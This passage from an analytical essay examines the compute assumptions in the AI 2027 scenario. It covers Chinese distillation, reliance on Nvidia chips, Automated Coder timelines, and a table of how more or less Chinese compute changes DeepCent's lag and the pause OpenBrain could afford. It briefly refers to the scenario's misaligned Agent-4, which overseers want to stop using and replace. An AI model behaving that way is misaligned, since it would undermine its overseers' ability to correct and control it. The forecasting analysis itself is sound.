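Another reason is distillation. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes this as a campaign to get around China's "large and growing" deficit in computing power. American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of it, but analysts don't think it is the only explanation, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). scaling01 found that Moonshot and Z.ai had been improving faster than American companies since the autumn of 2025, and suggested causes besides copying: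 it is easier to follow when the leader has shown what works, developers can train for popular public tests, and the comparison picks out the two Chinese companies that have done best.

Chinese models are also a poor measure of Chinese chips because DeepSeek and other leading companies still train largely on Nvidia hardware. How far their models lag therefore depends at least as much on how many Nvidia chips China can buy, rent or smuggle as on the quality of Ascends. A six-month lag in models neither confirms nor refutes the claim that Ascends are three years behind.

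But the objection is weaker for the most important part of *AI 2027*, where AI does most of the research by mid-2027 and more chips therefore mean more AI researchers. Copying from released models would help DeepCent less at that point because OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself, which is why the plot depends on a theft. Today's small gap shows that a follower can stay close while people do most of the research and the leaders sell access to their best models, but it is weak evidence about what would happen once both conditions end.

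### Can the assumptions be carried past 2028?

Kokotajlo and colleagues chose the chip assumptions in *AI 2027* for a takeoff in 2027 and 2028. Their forecast dates moved later during 2025 and earlier in early 2026, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that made its own estimates for the scenario. The dates moved slightly earlier again in August 2026.

These dates are for an Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In a simple estimate of when it will arrive, Lifland and colleagues take the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtract one, and assume that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo puts the factor at 2 today and at 20 for an Automated Coder, so the remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which is about 4.2 doublings. At five months each, the doublings take 21 months,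 until the spring of 2028.

If progress continues at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027. Halstead gives it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. All of these forecasts assume that only technical difficulty slows AI down, so government intervention could make the actual dates later.

The chip assumptions cover roughly the right years if Kokotajlo's estimate of when the decisive period begins is correct. Halstead, however, estimates a 40% chance that it begins after 2029, which is later than the assumptions were designed to cover.

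Epoch AI expects a steady lag until at least 2030, so a scenario set in 2029 could keep the three-year figure with little change. It would have to replace the 12% share, which already looks too high for 2026 and may be twice the real figure by the end of 2027. A scenario set in 2035 would need new estimates of both.

### What if China had half or twice as much?

In the story's August 2027, OpenBrain has about twice DeepCent's computing power, does research about twice as fast, and is two months ahead. The calculation assumes that the pace of research is proportional to computing power, and that DeepCent's lag depends on how much slower it is than OpenBrain. The last column shows the lag divided by DeepCent's pace relative to OpenBrain's, which is the time DeepCent would need to catch up if OpenBrain stopped.

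| Chinese computing power | DeepCent's pace relative to OpenBrain's | DeepCent's lag | Time to draw level during a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 25% | 3 months | 12 months |
| As in *AI 2027* | 50% | 2 months | 4 months |
| Twice as much | 100% | close to none | close to none |

Halving China's computing power lengthens the lag by only a month but triples the time OpenBrain could safely pause, because DeepCent is both further behind and slower to catch up. The exact numbers depend on the first assumption, about how pace grows with computing power. If pace grew only with the square root of computing power, the pause would last about seven months with half as much Chinese computing power and a little under two months with twice as much.

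If DeepCent had twice the computing power the scenario gives it, it would take the lead in the hopeful ending while OpenBrain was replacing Agent-4. Merging the American companies would then give OpenBrain 2.5 times DeepCent's computing power instead of five times. OpenBrain might still catch up, but a treaty would be a much safer way to buy time.

If China had half as much compute, the researchers who want to stop using Agent-4 could have truthfully told the committee that OpenBrain had a lead of about a year, and one changed vote would have produced a tie. But no one would have had to use the longer lead, and OpenBrain's leaders would have seen even less need for a treaty.

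American competitors could also use the extra time to catch up. *AI 2027* puts them three to nine months behind OpenBrain, but when the AI Futures Project graded the scenario, it found the top American companies zero to two months apart. A company that paused alone for a year would lose its lead to an American rival long before a Chinese one caught up. Fewer Chinese chips would make a pause safer only if the US government could hold all the American companies back together.

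China's hardware is heading toward the case with half as much, and any single Chinese company has even less because Beijing hasn't pooled the country's chips. By the scenario's logic, America should have more time to be careful in 2027 than the characters did, though a theft could take away some of that time. In the story, spies steal Agent-2 from a company protected against organized crime and disloyal employees, and Lifland and colleagues doubt that OpenAI or Anthropic is even that secure. Stolen weights would immediately remove most of a Chinese company's lag, but with a quarter of the leader's computing power, it would soon start falling behind again.
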